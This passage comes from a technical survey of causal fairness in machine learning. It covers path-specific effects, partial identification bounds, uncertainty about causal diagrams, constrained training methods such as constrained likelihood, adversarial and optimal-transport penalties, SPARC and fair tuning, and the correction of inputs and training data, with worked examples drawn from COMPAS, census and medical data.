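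Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". They argue that if the original diagram represents what we believe about the world, conclusions from an altered diagram no longer apply to the world. For decisions such as parole, they would rather admit failure, and wait for a better method, than make a correction that leaves discrimination in place.

They are right about audits. If a committee used applicants' neighbourhoods, deleting the arrow from neighbourhood to the decision doesn't change what the committee did. But someone who designs a new rule controls every arrow into its decisions. If the rule ignores the deleted inputs, no influence can reach the decision through them. The designer may lose legitimate information this way. For example, if neighbourhood is forbidden and affects exam grades, the algorithm would also delete the arrow from grades to the decision.

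Nabi and Shpitser suggest three alternatives. The best is to measure the hidden common cause, or a reliable stand-in for it, so that the effect becomes identified. For instance, recording each applicant's state of residence would answer Kruskal's objection. Measuring the hidden cause doesn't help with a recanting witness that is already in the records.

They also suggest limiting the effect along a larger set of paths that includes the forbidden ones and whose combined effect is identified. This works only if the effects along all these paths have the same sign. For instance, requiring a total effect of zero wouldn't rule out the direct effect of P4.

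If neither approach works, the auditor can calculate bounds on the effect. In the college example, the share of people who would have good opportunities in at least one group lies between two-thirds and 100%. The forbidden effect must therefore be between 0 and 17 points, and the two models give the two extremes. Because the range includes 0, the auditor can't tell whether the forbidden path has an effect on average.

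A regulator could also ask how group membership affects admission under the interventions on allowed variables that Salimi and colleagues propose. If an intervention gives every applicant poor preparation, switching everyone from group 0 to group 1 lowers the admission rate from 83% to 67% in both models. This effect is identified, and it shows that the college treats the groups differently at the same level of preparation. It is negative, whereas the path-specific effect is zero or positive because it leaves people's preparation as it would be in group 0. Anyone who would have good opportunities in group 0 is admitted with or without the switch, and the rest can only gain from it.

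### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When Nabi and Shpitser wrote, researchers had worked out bounds only for some special cases. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim present a method for any dataset of categorical variables. They represent each hidden cause as a variable with a limited number of values and prove that this loses nothing relevant. For four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes, 17 values are enough. The method then repeatedly draws hidden causes and equations that fit the data and calculates the effect for each draw. In a simulation with 50,000 people, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

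The intervals can be too wide to be useful. In the COMPAS data, the direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score was between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points. The indirect effect of being male was between −5.8 and +17.4 points. More data would narrow these intervals only up to a point, because part of their width comes from what can't be determined from the data. The intervals also depend on the method's starting assumptions about how likely different hidden causes are.

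Like Chikahara and colleagues, Yan and colleagues bound the share of people affected, but they count only the people whom a treatment harms, and do so separately for each path. Even a randomised trial can't reveal the exact share. They also show that a treatment can harm half the population along the direct path and the other half along the indirect path without harming anyone overall, because a benefit along one path offsets each person's harm along the other.

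Recorded background variables make these bounds tighter. Suppose a committee would admit 50% of applicants whether or not A is switched along the direct path. Anywhere from 0% to 50% of applicants could lose their place because of the switch. Now suppose half of the applicants are well qualified and have a 90% chance of admission either way, while the other half have a 10% chance. At most 10% of each half can lose their place, so the overall upper bound falls from 50% to 10%.

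Sensitivity analysis starts from the size of a hidden influence and asks how it would change the conclusion. Take the earlier interviewer who can judge an applicant's U, and suppose that the committee gives this judgement a weight of ρ and group 1 a bonus of k:

D = M + ρU + kA.

Since U is 2 points lower in group 1 at equal scores, the gap the auditor sees is k − 2ρ. If the auditor sees no gap and thinks ρ could be as high as 0.5, the bonus could be as large as 1 point. If group 1 is ahead by 1 point, the true bonus is zero only if ρ is −0.5, which would mean the committee penalises applicants for a high U. That seems unlikely, so the evidence of favouritism is fairly strong. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that also keeps the diagram fixed and varies the strength of hidden confounding.

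### When the diagram is uncertain

All these calculations start from a causal diagram, but an analyst rarely knows the right one. Arrows can connect ten variables in about 4.2 × 10^18 ways without forming a loop. Causal discovery algorithms narrow the choice by testing which independences hold in the data, but diagrams with different arrows can imply the same independences. For example, A → B → C and A ← B ← C both imply that A and C are independent given B.

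Valério and colleagues measure how much this matters. They resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect every diagram consistent with the results. For each diagram, they switch the protected attribute and count how many of a classifier's predictions change. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. The classifier, a logistic regression, used only X₁ and X₂.

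| Background assumption | Negative predictions that turn positive when A changes from 0 to 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| X₁ and X₂ don't affect A | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| No arrow A → X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |
| No arrow A → X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

Every row uses the same data and classifier, but the classifier looks very unfair under one assumption and almost perfectly fair under another. The interval in the last row is narrow because the remaining diagrams agree with one another, which is not evidence that the arrow is missing.

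The results also depend on the choice of algorithm. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three algorithms on the US census data that Zhang and colleagues had used. The first found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. The second also found a direct path from sex, but no path from race. The third, which allows for hidden common causes, found a fully directed path to income only from marital status and left the role of sex and race unresolved. Zanna and colleagues don't claim that the three diagrams are equally credible. They recommend that auditors report such findings as unresolved and write "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification" instead of concluding that race has no effect.

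Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared the causal diagrams produced by four algorithms with one drawn up with a medical expert. Their data covered 299 patients with heart failure, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. Each algorithm found between 6 and 10 of the 27 connections in the expert's diagram. The researchers estimated the effects of sex under the expert's diagram and one of the discovered diagrams, and calculated a ratio of fairness to predictive usefulness.

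| Effect of sex on death | Expert's diagram | Discovered diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.9% | +3.2% |
| Indirect | −4.5% | +5.0% |

Both effects changed sign, but this is weak evidence that the diagram reverses the conclusion. Under the expert's diagram, both estimates had standard deviations above 39%, so the estimates could easily be noise. The expert's diagram also contains loops, which the methods don't allow.

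The change in the variables' roles is more informative. Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was the only variable that was a mediator in both diagrams. All the other mediators became confounders in the discovered diagram, which moved their contributions from the indirect effect to the spurious effect. Their new role is hard to believe, since a blood test result would have to affect a patient's sex or share a cause with it.

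The COMPAS data show how much this kind of reclassification can matter:

| Analysis | What it audits | Assumption about race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | COMPAS score | Affects the score directly and through prior convictions | Direct effect multiplies the odds of a high-risk result by 2.1 |
| Plečko and Bareinboim | COMPAS prediction | Affects the prediction directly and through criminal record and current charge | Direct effect of 6.0 points, 7.7 through record and charge, 3.8 spurious |
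| Rho and colleagues | COMPAS score above 5 | No directed path to the score, but hidden common causes | Direct and indirect effects of zero, spurious effect of 23 to 28 points |
| Valério and colleagues | New classifiers that predict reoffending without using race | Comes before criminal history, with no hidden common causes | 27% to 42% of white defendants with a low-risk prediction would get a high-risk one if they were Black |

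These analyses use different comparison groups and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. They also explain the correlation between race and criminal history differently. Valério and colleagues assume no hidden common causes and no effect of criminal history on race, so their algorithm can account for a correlation between the two only with arrows leading out of race. Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes, and in their diagram the whole racial difference in scores comes from those causes.

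Under Rho and colleagues' diagram, COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. They still consider the spurious effect unfair, because nobody knows all of its causes. Some effects in their analysis are zero because the diagram has no arrows for them, so those zeros have no margin of error. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, race affects criminal records, and the zero for the indirect effect is probably wrong.

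In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) tries to make a predictor fair without knowing the full diagram. The method sorts variables into clusters and learns only the arrows between clusters, which requires far fewer statistical tests. In a hiring example for a physically demanding job, gender and nationality form the protected cluster, physical test scores form the allowed one, and medical results and education make up two more. The goal is for predictions to have the same distribution whatever the protected attributes are, once an intervention has fixed the physical test scores. This requirement avoids nested counterfactuals, so it needs no cross-world assumption.

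The direction of some arrows between clusters is unknown, so the method can't determine exactly which variables to adjust for to remove confounding. It lists the possible sets, at least one of which is right for the true diagram, and trains the predictor to reduce the largest unfairness found with any of them. The arrows into the prediction are known because the designer has the predictor's formula. The method still assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes, and the COMPAS analyses differ on this point.

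## Constraining the model during training

A designer who has a causal diagram, or at least a list of allowed variables, can enforce the restriction while training the model. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error, and constrained training does the same but either considers only predictors that meet the fairness requirement or adds a penalty for departing from it. The earliest methods used a few linear equations, while recent ones train neural networks on census records and medical images.

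### Cancelling a proxy's influence

In 2017 Kilbertus and colleagues published a procedure that removes proxy discrimination from a linear predictor. The designer starts with the equations and the name of the proxy. Suppose a lender treats the rating of an applicant's neighbourhood (Z) as a proxy for race (A), and that both affect the applicant's savings (X):

Z = 2A + W₁, X = A + Z + W₂, D = pZ + qX.

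The noise terms W₁ and W₂ are independent with variance 1, and A is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The lender has to choose the weights p and q.

1. **Intervene on the proxy.** Replace the equation for Z with Z = z, which cuts the arrow from A to Z.
2. **Substitute the equations.** The decision becomes D = (p + q)z + q(A + W₂).
3. **Set the proxy's total coefficient to zero.** This requires p = −q.
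4. **Fit what remains.** The predictor is D = q(X − Z), and the lender chooses q to predict repayment as well as possible.

The result uses savings minus the part that neighbourhood (Z) explains. Leaving out Z alone wouldn't be enough, because neighbourhood would affect the decision through savings anyway. Race still affects the decision along A → X → D, which the benevolent default permits.

This method can fail if the lender misestimates the proxy's effect on the other inputs, which is 1 here. If the lender regresses savings on neighbourhood alone, the estimate is 1.25, because race raises both. Subtracting 1.25Z leaves A − 0.25Z + W₂, so a better neighbourhood now lowers the prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against this shortcut. Including race in the regression would give the correct value, provided that neighbourhood and savings have no other common cause.

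### Why a model may need the protected attribute

The same procedure causes problems when the designer wants to remove all of the protected attribute's influence except what passes through an allowed variable. Suppose an employer allows influence through the test score M and also has an interviewer's rating, X = A + M + W. The interviewer favours group 1 (A = 1) by one point, and W is useful information about the applicant that the score doesn't capture.

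If the decision is D = pM + qX, the employer can imagine drawing everyone's score at random from the population, so that A no longer affects it. Substituting the equation for X gives

D = (p + q)M + qA + qW.

The forbidden influence disappears only if q = 0, which means discarding the rating. Doing so also loses W and closes the path A → M → X → D, which the sceptical default permits. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that a predictor without access to A generally can't remove the forbidden influence without also removing allowed influence. In the lending example, the predictor could offset the neighbourhood's influence because neighbourhood was one of its inputs.

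If the employer has access to A, it can subtract the interviewer's favouritism from the rating and use D = pM + q(X − A). The corrected rating, X − A, equals M + W, so it keeps all the useful information. However, the formula deducts q points from members of group 1, which a court might regard as disparate treatment even though it corrects a bias. An auditor who switched A while holding M and X fixed would see the same penalty. The auditor has to let the rating change with A to see that the forbidden influence is zero.

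### Constrained likelihood

Nabi and Shpitser replaced this algebra with a general optimisation problem. The designer supplies a causal diagram in which the forbidden effect is identified, statistical models with adjustable parameters α, and the lowest and highest effects that the regulator will tolerate. The procedure is then:

maximise L(data; α) subject to ε_l ≤ g(α) ≤ ε_u.

L is the likelihood, the probability that the models assign to the observed data, and g(α) is the estimated effect along the forbidden paths. Nabi and Shpitser call the resulting distribution the "fair world". It is as close as possible to the observed distribution while keeping the effect within the bounds.

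For a linear regression where only the direct arrow is forbidden, g(α) is the coefficient on A. In the running example, bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 give the predictor 0.125 + 0.5A + 1.125M. Setting both bounds to zero removes A from the regression and gives P2 = 0.25 + 1.25M, where the score's coefficient includes part of the forbidden effect.

Nabi and Shpitser also suggest using the bounds to increase an effect. For example, a university with an affirmative-action policy could set a lower bound above zero for the effect along certain paths.

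#### Predictions for new people

The constraint can change the fitted equations for both the mediator and the outcome Y. A new applicant's mediator still comes from the real world, so entering it into the fair-world equation for Y doesn't guarantee a fair prediction. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes this as a key difficulty.

Nabi and Shpitser's solution is to use only those features whose distribution the constraint leaves alone, and to average over the fair-world values of the others. If estimating the effect requires models of both the mediator and the outcome, the prediction uses only A and the background variables C:

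E*[Y | A, C] = Σ_m E*[Y | A, M = m, C] × P*(M = m | A, C).

The stars mark quantities from the fair world. If the estimate also requires a model of A, only C remains.

Chiappa and Gillam object that this deliberately ignores facts about the applicant. It can also produce strange predictors. Averaging P2 over the scores in each group gives 0.25 + 2.5A, so the prediction depends only on group membership and not on the applicant's score. The averaging is unnecessary here because the constraint changes only the equation for Y.

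#### The COMPAS and census experiments

Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. They predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, treated prior convictions as an allowed channel and forbade the direct effect of race. They used random sampling to fit a model made of many small decision trees, and rejected every sampled model that broke the constraint.

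| Model | Direct effect of race (odds ratio) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.3 | 67.8% |
| Constrained | between 0.95 and 1.05 | 66.4% |
| Race dropped | not reported | 64.0% |

In the unconstrained model, switching a white defendant's race to Black along the direct path would multiply the odds of reoffending by 1.3 (an odds ratio of 1 means no effect). The constraint removed most of this effect and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while dropping race from the model lowered it by 3.8 points.

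Nabi and Shpitser attribute the difference to race being informative. But the constrained model can still use race, provided race's average effect stays within the bounds. It may raise the prediction for some Black defendants and lower it for others, which would satisfy the constraint without treating people equally. The comparison therefore doesn't show that constraining a model is better than dropping the attribute.

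Their second experiment predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. They forbade the direct effect of sex and every path through marital status, which together had an odds ratio of 3.16. Constraining this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%, which is lower than the accuracy of about 75% from predicting a low income for everyone. Much of the loss probably comes from the averaging, which discards each person's marital status, education and occupation. Dropping sex from the model kept accuracy at 82% but left the paths through marital status open.

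#### Wrong models and average effects

If the outcome model is wrong, the constraint can appear to hold when it doesn't. Nabi and Shpitser simulated data with a direct effect of about 3.01 and fitted an outcome model of the wrong form. They used this model to estimate the effect at 2.7, and the optimisation then brought the estimate between −0.5 and 0.5. But when they checked the constrained model with a more robust estimator, the effect was still 3.07.

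They recommend estimators that don't depend on the outcome model. One weights people by the probability of their group and mediator values. Another combines models of A, M and Y, and gives the right answer in large samples if any two of the three are correct.

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives formulas for the best constrained predictor without restricting it to a particular form, such as a straight line. The formulas adjust the best unconstrained predictor just enough to satisfy the constraint, and the paper also gives robust methods for estimating them.

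More flexibility isn't always fairer, as the running example shows. Suppose the noise is normal and the average direct effect must be zero with group 0 as the baseline. The predictor with the smallest squared error is then approximately:

- Group 0: M + 0.018
- Group 1: M + 1 − 0.018 × e^(2 − 2M)

At a score of 1, members of group 1 still receive predictions 0.96 points higher than members of group 0. They have an advantage at every score above −1, a range that includes 99.9% of their group. The formula offsets this advantage with large deductions at very low scores, such as 7 points at a score of −2. Such scores are common enough in group 0 to affect the average, but almost nobody in group 1 has one. A designer who uses a flexible model therefore needs a constraint that holds at each score, not only on average.

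### From predictions to decisions

An action based on a fair prediction can still be unfair. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) extended constrained likelihood to rules that choose actions. Their example is a child-abuse hotline, where a screener decides whether to send a caseworker (D). Race (A) affects facts about the family (M), and the outcome (Y) combines two possible harms to the child: removal from the family and a hospital stay due to abuse or neglect.

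They distinguish two sources of unfairness. The historical records may reflect past discrimination, which a rule learned from them would continue. The new rule may also introduce discrimination of its own, for instance by using race directly. They therefore constrain two effects:

- On the decision: E[D(a, M(a′))] − E[D(a′)]
- On the outcome: E[Y(a, D(a, M(a′)), M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

The first expression is the direct effect of race on the screener's decision. The second is the effect of race on the outcome, both directly and through that decision, with the facts about the family held at their baseline values. An agency that makes several decisions in sequence needs one such constraint for each decision and one for the final outcome.

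The procedure estimates a fair world that satisfies these constraints, then searches for the rule with the best expected outcome in that world. Nabi and colleagues prove that applying the rule appropriately to new cases keeps the constrained effects within their bounds, even though the agency doesn't control everything that follows its decision.

The guarantee depends on the causal diagram and the fitted models. The agency has to infer from past records what would have happened if it had acted differently, and it can't easily check the answer. For example, if screeners visited some families because of a worrying tone of voice that nobody recorded, the records could make visits look more harmful than they are.

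### Penalties on conditional dependence

Estimating path-specific effects requires a causal diagram. A designer who has only a list of allowed variables can penalise the dependence between D and A given M instead:

minimise prediction loss + λ × (dependence of D on A given M).

A larger λ gives fairness more weight relative to accuracy. The dependence is hard to measure in a form that gradient-based training can reduce, especially when few people share the same value of M.

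#### The adversarial penalty

In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a solution called the derivable conditional fairness regularizer. "Derivable" here means differentiable, and a regularizer is a penalty added to the training loss. The method uses three neural networks. An encoder turns a person's features, including A, into a list of numbers R. A predictor calculates D from R. An adversary takes R and M and produces a number h between 0 and 1 as a guess about A.

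The penalty is the largest value that any adversary could achieve for

Q(h) = E[1(A = 1) × P(A = 0 | M) × h(R, M)] − E[1(A = 0) × P(A = 1 | M) × h(R, M)].

The expression 1(A = 1) equals 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. The probabilities are weights that prevent the adversary from raising Q by guessing A from M alone. Suppose 80% of the people with a certain test score belong to group 1. Each of them gets a weight of 0.2, and each member of group 0 gets a weight of 0.8, so the two groups have equal total weight at that score. The adversary can then make Q positive only if R contains information about A that M doesn't. If the largest possible Q is zero, R is independent of A given M, and so is any decision based on R.

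Each training round updates the encoder and predictor once to reduce the total loss, then updates the adversary several times to increase Q. Afterwards, the designer freezes the encoder and refines the predictor. In practice, Xu and colleagues use a squared-error version of the penalty, which is easier to optimise and never smaller than the original.

The experiments used three datasets, with occupation (14 values), education (7 values) and the severity of a criminal charge (2 values) as the allowed variables. They compared the new penalty with an older adversarial method, adapted to conditional parity for the comparison. The new penalty generally gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness, and on the two census datasets it also reached smaller gaps between the groups.

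Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a disparity can be large even when the penalty is small. For a yes-or-no decision, the penalty at each value of M is the gap in approval rates multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is one group's share of the people with that value. In Berkeley's department B, women made up only 4% of the applicants, so this factor is 0.04. In department D they made up 47%, and the factor is 0.25. So the same gap counts about six times as much per applicant in department D, and the penalty does little to correct a large disparity against a small minority.

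#### The optimal-transport penalty

Ghassemi and colleagues' FairLeap method penalises the disparity itself by adding their first audit measure, the weighted average of Wasserstein distances, to the loss. They use a smooth approximation because the exact distance is hard to optimise.

A companion method, FairBiT, compares the joint distribution of M and the prediction in one group with that in the other. The comparison is based on moving people from one distribution to the other, with a large penalty for any change in M. Training is possible because this penalty is finite, rather than infinite as in the second audit measure.

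They trained small neural networks on four datasets, on drug use, income, law-school performance and crime rates. For each method they plotted accuracy against disparity at different penalty strengths. On all four datasets, FairBiT had settings that no competing method beat on both accuracy and FairBiT's own measure of disparity at once. FairLeap did equally well on its own measure. These comparisons favored each method by using the measure it was designed to reduce, but both also performed well on the other's measure.

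These penalties require A during training but not at decision time. A bank can have a separate team hold the data on race, calculate the penalty's gradients and pass only the gradients to the model's developers. But the resulting model has the problem that Kilbertus and colleagues identified. Without A, it can't subtract the interviewer's favouritism from the rating, so the penalty reduces the weight on the rating instead. As in the audits, M must be discrete or binned.

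Neither kind of penalty distinguishes closed paths from forbidden paths whose effects cancel out. The employer who gives group 1 a bonus and deducts points for years out of work would incur no penalty.

### SPARC and medical images

The path-specific methods above require estimating probability distributions, which is impractical when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. *SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues) avoids this by reducing the path restriction to a conditional independence.

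The paper's diagram has two routes from a patient's sex (A) to a model's diagnosis (D). The allowed route is A → Y → X → D, in which sex affects whether the patient has a disease (Y), and the disease affects the X-ray image (X). The forbidden route is A → X → D, in which sex affects the image in ways unrelated to the disease, for example through breast tissue.

Tian and colleagues prove that the forbidden effect is zero if the image satisfies X ⟂ A | Y. Under this condition, images of patients with the same disease status have the same distribution in both sexes, so switching sex along A → X has no effect. The diagnosis then also satisfies equalized odds, which the designer can measure.

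Real X-rays don't satisfy the condition, so SPARC alters them in two stages:

1. Train a diagnostic model that preserves as much information from the image as possible, then freeze it.
2. Train a generator that adds a faint mask to each image, together with an adversary that predicts the patient's sex from the masked image and the true diagnosis. The generator's training rewards masks that make the adversary fail while keeping the diagnosis accurate.

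The finished system needs only the image, because the adversary is used only during training. The table compares adversarial training with ordinary training on two pneumonia datasets and one lung cancer staging dataset. The last column shows the difference between men and women in the share of positive cases that the model detects.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | AUC | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
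| MIMIC-CXR (pneumonia) | ordinary | 85.5% | 63.9% | 5.1 points |
| | SPARC | 84.3% | 62.1% | 2.0 points |
| CheXpert (pneumonia) | ordinary | 85.9% | 65.9% | 5.1 points |
| | SPARC | 85.8% | 65.0% | 1.0 point |
| TCGA-LUAD (cancer stage) | ordinary | 98.5% | 98.6% | 3.6 points |
| | SPARC | 97.9% | 98.2% | 1.4 points |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Both pneumonia models are weak by this measure, and their accuracy is probably high because one of the two answers is much more common than the other. The small loss of accuracy on pneumonia is therefore less impressive than it looks.

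The X-ray results measure gaps between groups, not causal effects. Tian and colleagues measured the causal effects in a simulation with known equations. SPARC reduced the direct effect from 0.284 to 0.027 and kept the indirect effect at 0.171, close to its true value of 0.182. An older adversarial method reduced the direct effect almost as much, to 0.038, but also cut the indirect effect to 0.061. The simulation is better evidence than the X-ray results that SPARC can separate the two paths, although its input was a single number rather than an image.

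As with equalized odds in general, conditioning on the true outcome suits this problem only because the disease causes what appears on the X-ray. Errors in the recorded diagnoses also affect the method. If doctors miss pneumonia more often in women, the labels will contain that bias and SPARC will treat it as allowed. Training can also be unstable. On CheXpert, increasing the mask's strength from 0.3 to 0.4 widened the detection gap from 2.5 to 4.6 points.

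### Training towards a target effect

Most of these methods leave the size of the allowed influence uncontrolled. The neural method that Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 gives every channel the target set by their earlier matching rule: zero if the channel is forbidden, and the effect of A on the real outcome if it is allowed. Training then minimises

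prediction loss + λ(direct effect − target)² + λ(indirect effect − target)² + similar terms for the spurious effects.

This is a Lagrangian form of the problem, which turns strict constraints into weighted penalties. The designer needs only the groups of variables in the standard fairness model, not a full diagram.

In the running example, suppose the direct arrow is forbidden and the path through the score is allowed, so the target effects are 0 and 2 respectively. With squared-error loss and a linear predictor, λ = 1 gives weights of 0.17 on the group and 1.07 on the score, while λ = 10 gives 0.02 and 1.01. As λ grows, the predictor approaches P3 = 0.5 + M. If the designer penalised only the direct effect, the predictor would approach P2 instead.

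To choose λ, Plečko and Bareinboim set aside some of the data and search by repeated halving:

1. Take the midpoint of the range of possible values and train a network with that λ.
2. Estimate the network's effects on the data set aside, and test whether each differs significantly from its target.
3. If any does, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue with the lower half, since a smaller penalty might be enough.

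They applied the method to salaries in 2018 US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. Removing the direct and indirect effects substantially narrowed the gap between the salaries predicted for men and women. They also used the trained networks to measure how much closing each channel worsens the predictions.

When data are scarce, the search may return a network that misses its targets, because a small test sample rarely yields a significant difference and the search keeps lowering λ. The targets are also averages, so a flexible network could meet them while treating people with particular scores very differently. The method assumes that the data contain all the relevant confounders. The network also takes A as an input.

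### Tuning the slopes

*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, published in May 2026, penalises slopes instead of average effects. Its "fair tuning" algorithm takes a dataset and a diagram that shows which direct causes of the outcome are allowed. It first trains an ordinary network, D₀, to predict the outcome. It then makes a copy, D, and adjusts it to minimise

difference between D and D₀ + λ₁|∂D/∂a| + λ₂|∂D/∂m − ∂D₀/∂m|.

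The middle term reduces the direct influence of A. The last term keeps the slope in the allowed variable M the same as in the original network, so that M doesn't absorb the influence removed from A. The algorithm computes these slopes at each person's data, so opposite effects can't cancel as they can in an average. In the running example, D₀ would be P1 = A + M. Tuning would keep the slope of 1 in M and flatten the slope in A, which leads to P3.

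Replacing everyone's A in P1 with the average of 0.5, much as in the discrimination-free insurance price, also gives P3. Edström and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations. Replacing the attribute with its average worked well when the outcome was a sum of the inputs. It predicted poorly when the outcome was the product of the protected attribute and two allowed variables, because the attribute's average was zero and the correct formula would then predict roughly zero for everyone.

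Fair tuning did better on the product only by leaving some of the attribute's direct influence in place. The designer sets this compromise with the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The algorithm copies the slopes of the original network, D₀, so if D₀ has learned the wrong slope, perhaps because few people in one group have high scores, tuning will preserve the error. The basic version also handles only direct effects. For a longer forbidden path, the designer has to replace each variable along it in turn with a tuned version.

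### What each method needs and guarantees

The methods that require the least causal knowledge also give the weakest causal guarantees. All the guarantees in the table depend on the designer's labels being right. Those in the last four rows hold only approximately, because a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

| Method | Causal diagram | Labels | A at decision time | Guarantee |
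|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear procedure for proxies | full, with coefficients | proxies | no, but needs the proxy | changing the proxy doesn't change the distribution of decisions |
| Linear procedure for allowed variables | full, with coefficients | allowed variables | yes, unless the designer drops affected inputs | no influence except through allowed variables |
| Constrained likelihood | full | forbidden paths | depends on the estimator | average forbidden effect within bounds in the fitted model |
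| Adversarial penalty | none | allowed variables | yes, in the original design | D ⟂ A given M if the penalty reaches zero |
| Optimal-transport penalty | none | allowed variables | no | similar decisions in both groups at each value of M |
| SPARC | fixed, with the outcome causing the input | true outcome is the allowed variable | no | small direct effect and nearly equalized odds |
| Lagrangian training | variables sorted into groups | allowed channels | yes | average effects near their targets |
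| Fair tuning | direct causes of the outcome | allowed and forbidden arrows | yes, with little influence | slopes near their targets for the people in the training data |

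## Correcting the data or the inputs

Constrained training changes how a model learns. A designer can also leave the learning algorithm alone and change the training records, a new person's inputs or the finished predictions. This approach suits an organisation that buys its models from another company or trains many models on the same data.

### Correcting one person's inputs

Chiappa and Gillam correct the inputs at prediction time. They fit a causal model to the data, use it to infer each new person's noise terms, and recompute the features that A affects along forbidden paths. When recomputing, they set A to its baseline value on the forbidden arrows and keep its actual value everywhere else.

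The calculation is the same as the earlier three-step check of P1, except that its result is now used as the prediction. With both channels forbidden and group 0 as the baseline, someone in group 1 with a score of 3 has U = 1, so their corrected score is 1 and their prediction is 1. P1 predicts 4 for the same person. Someone in group 0 with the same U has a real score of 1 and also gets a prediction of 1.

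The predictions depend on which group is the baseline. Correcting everyone to group 0 makes each prediction equal U, so predictions average 0 even though performance averages 1.5. Correcting everyone to group 1 makes each prediction 3 + U. Averaging the two corrected predictions gives 1.5 + U, which is P4 and equals 2.5 for this person.

If only the direct arrow is forbidden, the score needs no correction. Averaging over both baselines then gives P3 = 0.5 + M, as it did for the discrimination-free insurance price.

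With several mediators, the correction is applied to each arrow separately. Suppose applicants also take a training course with a grade L = A + M + W. The employer forbids every path through the score but allows the direct influence of group on the grade. Someone in group 1 with a score of 3 and a grade of 5 has U = 1 and W = 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. The corrected score is 1, and the corrected grade is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The correction removes the two points that group added to the grade through the score but keeps the one point it added directly. It also keeps W, which Nabi and Shpitser's averaging over affected features would discard.

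### When the fitted model is wrong

The inferred noise is whatever the fitted equations fail to explain, so any mistake in the equations ends up there. Suppose that scores are really twice as spread out in group 1:

M = 2A + (1 + A)U.

A designer who still assumes M = 2A + U will correct some scores wrongly. Someone in group 1 with U = 1 scores 4. The wrong equation gives a noise term of 2 and a corrected score of 2, but this person would have scored 1 in group 0. The inferred noise is also related to group membership, because very large and very small values come mostly from group 1. Chiappa and Gillam showed the same problem in a simulation where the fitted model lacked a non-linear term.

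To correct this, Chiappa and Gillam give each affected feature a hidden variable H, representing what is particular to the person, and replace the linear equations with neural networks. Another network estimates H from the person's features. Training penalizes differences in H's distribution between the two groups. To make a prediction, the system draws many values of H for the person, recomputes the features for each one and averages the results. Kusner and colleagues had already used hidden variables, but without such a penalty. Chiappa and Gillam showed that, without it, the hidden variable can absorb a term missing from the model and depend on the protected attribute A.

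The penalty compares the groups as wholes, so it can miss errors for individuals. If a model deducts too little from the scores of older people in group 1 and too much from those of younger people, the errors can cancel out. H may then have the same distribution in both groups even though most individual corrections are wrong.

Chiappa and Gillam's experiments date from 2018, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. In the first, they altered the six-department Berkeley data so that admissions favoured men and disadvantaged women. A rule that predicted admission from department alone, which is the ideal fair rule here, was right for 67.9% of applicants, and a rule that also used sex was right for 71.6%. Their method was right for 67.1%. Department needed no correction, but they passed it through a hidden variable anyway to see how much information this would lose, and accuracy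 was less than one percentage point below that of the department-only rule. The bias affected both sexes, so neither could serve as a baseline, and they averaged over the two as P4 does.

The second experiment used Adult, a benchmark of US census data on income. Chiappa and Gillam forbade the direct effect of sex and every path through marital status. They trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then switched it on.

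| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Difference between the sexes in the hidden variable for marital status (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

When accuracy was 81.66%, the hidden variable still differed greatly between the sexes, so the predictor was not fair. By step 8,000, the penalty had removed almost all of this difference and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Further training barely improved fairness, and the final accuracy of 73.98% is no better than a classifier that ignores the features would achieve. Stopping at step 15,000 would have given 79.41%, well above the 72% that Nabi and Shpitser reached with the same attributes, but a designer would need a rule for when to stop.

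On a German dataset of loan applicants, accuracy after 8,000 steps was 76.00% with or without the correction. The test covered only 300 people.

### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues change the training records instead. Their system, Capuchin, builds on the result that a classifier is justifiably fair if it fits its training data closely and the recorded outcome is independent of the disallowed variables given the allowed ones. Capuchin treats this independence as a database constraint, like a rule that no two customers may share an account number, and adds or deletes as few records as it can to satisfy it.

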